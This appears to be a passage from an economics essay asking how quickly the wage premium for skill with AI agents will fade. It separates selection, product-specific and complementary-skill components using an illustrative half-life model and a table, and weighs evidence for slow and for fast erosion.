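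*Practice Makes Perfect* isolated exposed occupations and found that the return to a year of schooling there fell by 0.55 log points, from 7.5. For a four-year degree, the drop is about 2 log points. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), an earlier version of Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín's wage study, found that new hires in junior and mid-level positions at exposed firms also had less education than before.

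A degree could still help someone check an agent's work. But an AI system can also supply much of the knowledge that a degree teaches, whereas an office computer in 1990 could not write a legal memo. The skill that complements agents may be closer to practice in a particular field than to general schooling.

### What a 10 percent gap might contain

An invented example shows how the different parts of the skill could affect a measured premium. Suppose workers who are fluent with agents earn 10 percent more than similar colleagues. Of this gap, 3 points are selection, because the users would have earned more anyway. Another 4 points are payment for operating the current product, with a half-life of one year. The last 3 points are payment for complementary skill, such as checking results and knowing the field, and these don't decline. After t years, the gap in percent is

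gap = 3 + 3 + 4 × 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)

After two years, the premium for operating the product has fallen from 4 percentage points to 1, and the total wage gap is 7 percent. After four years, that premium is 0.25 points and the gap is 6.25 percent. Almost all of the premium for operating the product has gone by then, but the total gap hides this because well over half of it remains.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The half-life is one year unless the row gives another.

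| Assumption | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 4 years | Payment for operating the product after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection 3, product 4, complementary skill 3 | 7.0% | 6.25% | 0.25 points |
| The same, with a half-life of six months | 6.25% | 6.0% | 0.02 points |
| The same, with a half-life of three years | 8.5% | 7.6% | 1.6 points |
| Selection 7, product 2, complementary skill 1 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 0.1 points |
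| Selection 1, product 8, complementary skill 1 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| Selection 3, product 4, complementary skill 3 growing 10% a year | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0.25 points |

A wage gap of 8.5 percent after two years could mean that product knowledge lasts a long time or that most of the gap was selection from the start. The first explanation would favor taking a course, and the second would not. If complementary skill gains 10 percent in value each year, the gap falls to about 7.5 percent after almost three years and then starts to rise, even though the premium for operating the product keeps shrinking.

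The half-life matters a great deal to a person who learns only the product. Ignoring interest, the total extra pay from learning it once is

total = starting premium × half-life ÷ ln 2

With a starting premium of 4 percent and a half-life of one year, the premium adds up to about 5.8 percent of a year's pay, or $4,600 on a salary of $80,000. With a half-life of six months, the total is $2,300, which barely covers the $2,000 cost of learning in the earlier example. With a half-life of three years, it is about $13,900.

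### The case for slow erosion

Demand for agent skills may continue to exceed supply. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that less than 1 percent of job searches on Indeed in early 2026 were for AI roles, while nearly 5 percent of job advertisements mentioned AI. The gap remained when Indeed used the same keywords to count both. The share of advertisements mentioning agent skills nearly quadrupled in a year, growing faster than the number of AI users.

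The search figures are weak evidence of a shortage, though. An accountant who knows how to use agents will usually search for accounting jobs, and some of the advertisements mention AI only for show.

A better argument is that each new version makes the skill scarce again. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) uses text data to show that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. In the model from an earlier version, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), graduates learn new technologies faster than others, but this advantage fades as each technology becomes standardised and easier to use. If new technologies arrive quickly enough, graduates always have a new one to learn and their wage premium stays high.

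Pay in new occupations fits this account. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* reports a premium of about 9 percent for technology-linked occupations that appeared between 2000 and 2018, about 3.5 percent for those from 1980 to 2000, and almost nothing for those from the 1970s. The drop from 9 to 3.5 percent, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, implies a half-life of about 14 years. But these are whole occupations, which take longer to learn than a product, and the newer ones may have paid better from the start.

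If this case is right, the premium for agent skills should hold up in comparisons of similar jobs at the same employer, even as more workers learn them. The newest skills should pay the most. Workers who keep learning should keep their lead, while those who stop after learning one agent should lose it within a few years. The overall premium would then stay steady even as some workers lost theirs, as in the cohort effect among engineers.

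Even workers who keep learning would gain only part of a steady premium. If the product premium is 4 percent of $80,000, or $3,200 a year, and keeping up costs $2,000 a year, the worker gains $1,200 a year.

### The case for fast erosion

Agents may soon need much less direction. Some of the knowledge of how to operate them is already available as "agent skills", which are files of instructions that anyone can copy and that an agent loads when it needs them. *SkillNet* (2026), a system for creating and sharing such files, cites a tool called Skill Seekers that converts documentation websites, code repositories and PDFs into skills for Claude. When anyone can download the security analyst's instruction file for free, the ability to write a good one no longer sets the analyst apart.

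Researchers are still testing how much these files help. *SkillNet* cites several benchmarks for this purpose, including one on whether agent skills "actually help" in real software engineering. It also cites papers describing software that generates and improves the files automatically, which would remove another part of the user's work.

Axios (2026) reported that a Google study of two weeks of Gemini use in April 2026 found broad use of AI at work but limited full automation. The study left out Google's business products, where automation may be more common. *Who Delegates to AI?* found that people mostly delegate tasks that current tools can already handle, so delegation should spread as the tools improve, even if users don't get better at choosing tasks.

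If agents need less direction, beginners should catch up with experienced users of the same product, and more quickly with each release. The premium in strict comparisons should then fall towards zero within a year or two. Job advertisements might mention agents more often but offer no extra pay for using them, because every applicant can. Experienced analysts would still earn more than new analysts, whether or not they were early users of agents.

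Agents could also take over the checking. Suppose 1.5 of the 3 points for complementary skill in the example pay for checking results, and those 1.5 points also begin to halve every year. The gap then falls to 5.9 percent after two years and 4.8 percent after four. Of what remains, 3 points are selection, and the other 1.5 points of complementary skill pay for knowing the field, which would include deciding what to do about a break-in and answering for that decision. In that case, pay should fall for people whose main job is to review an agent's output and hold up for those who make the resulting decisions.
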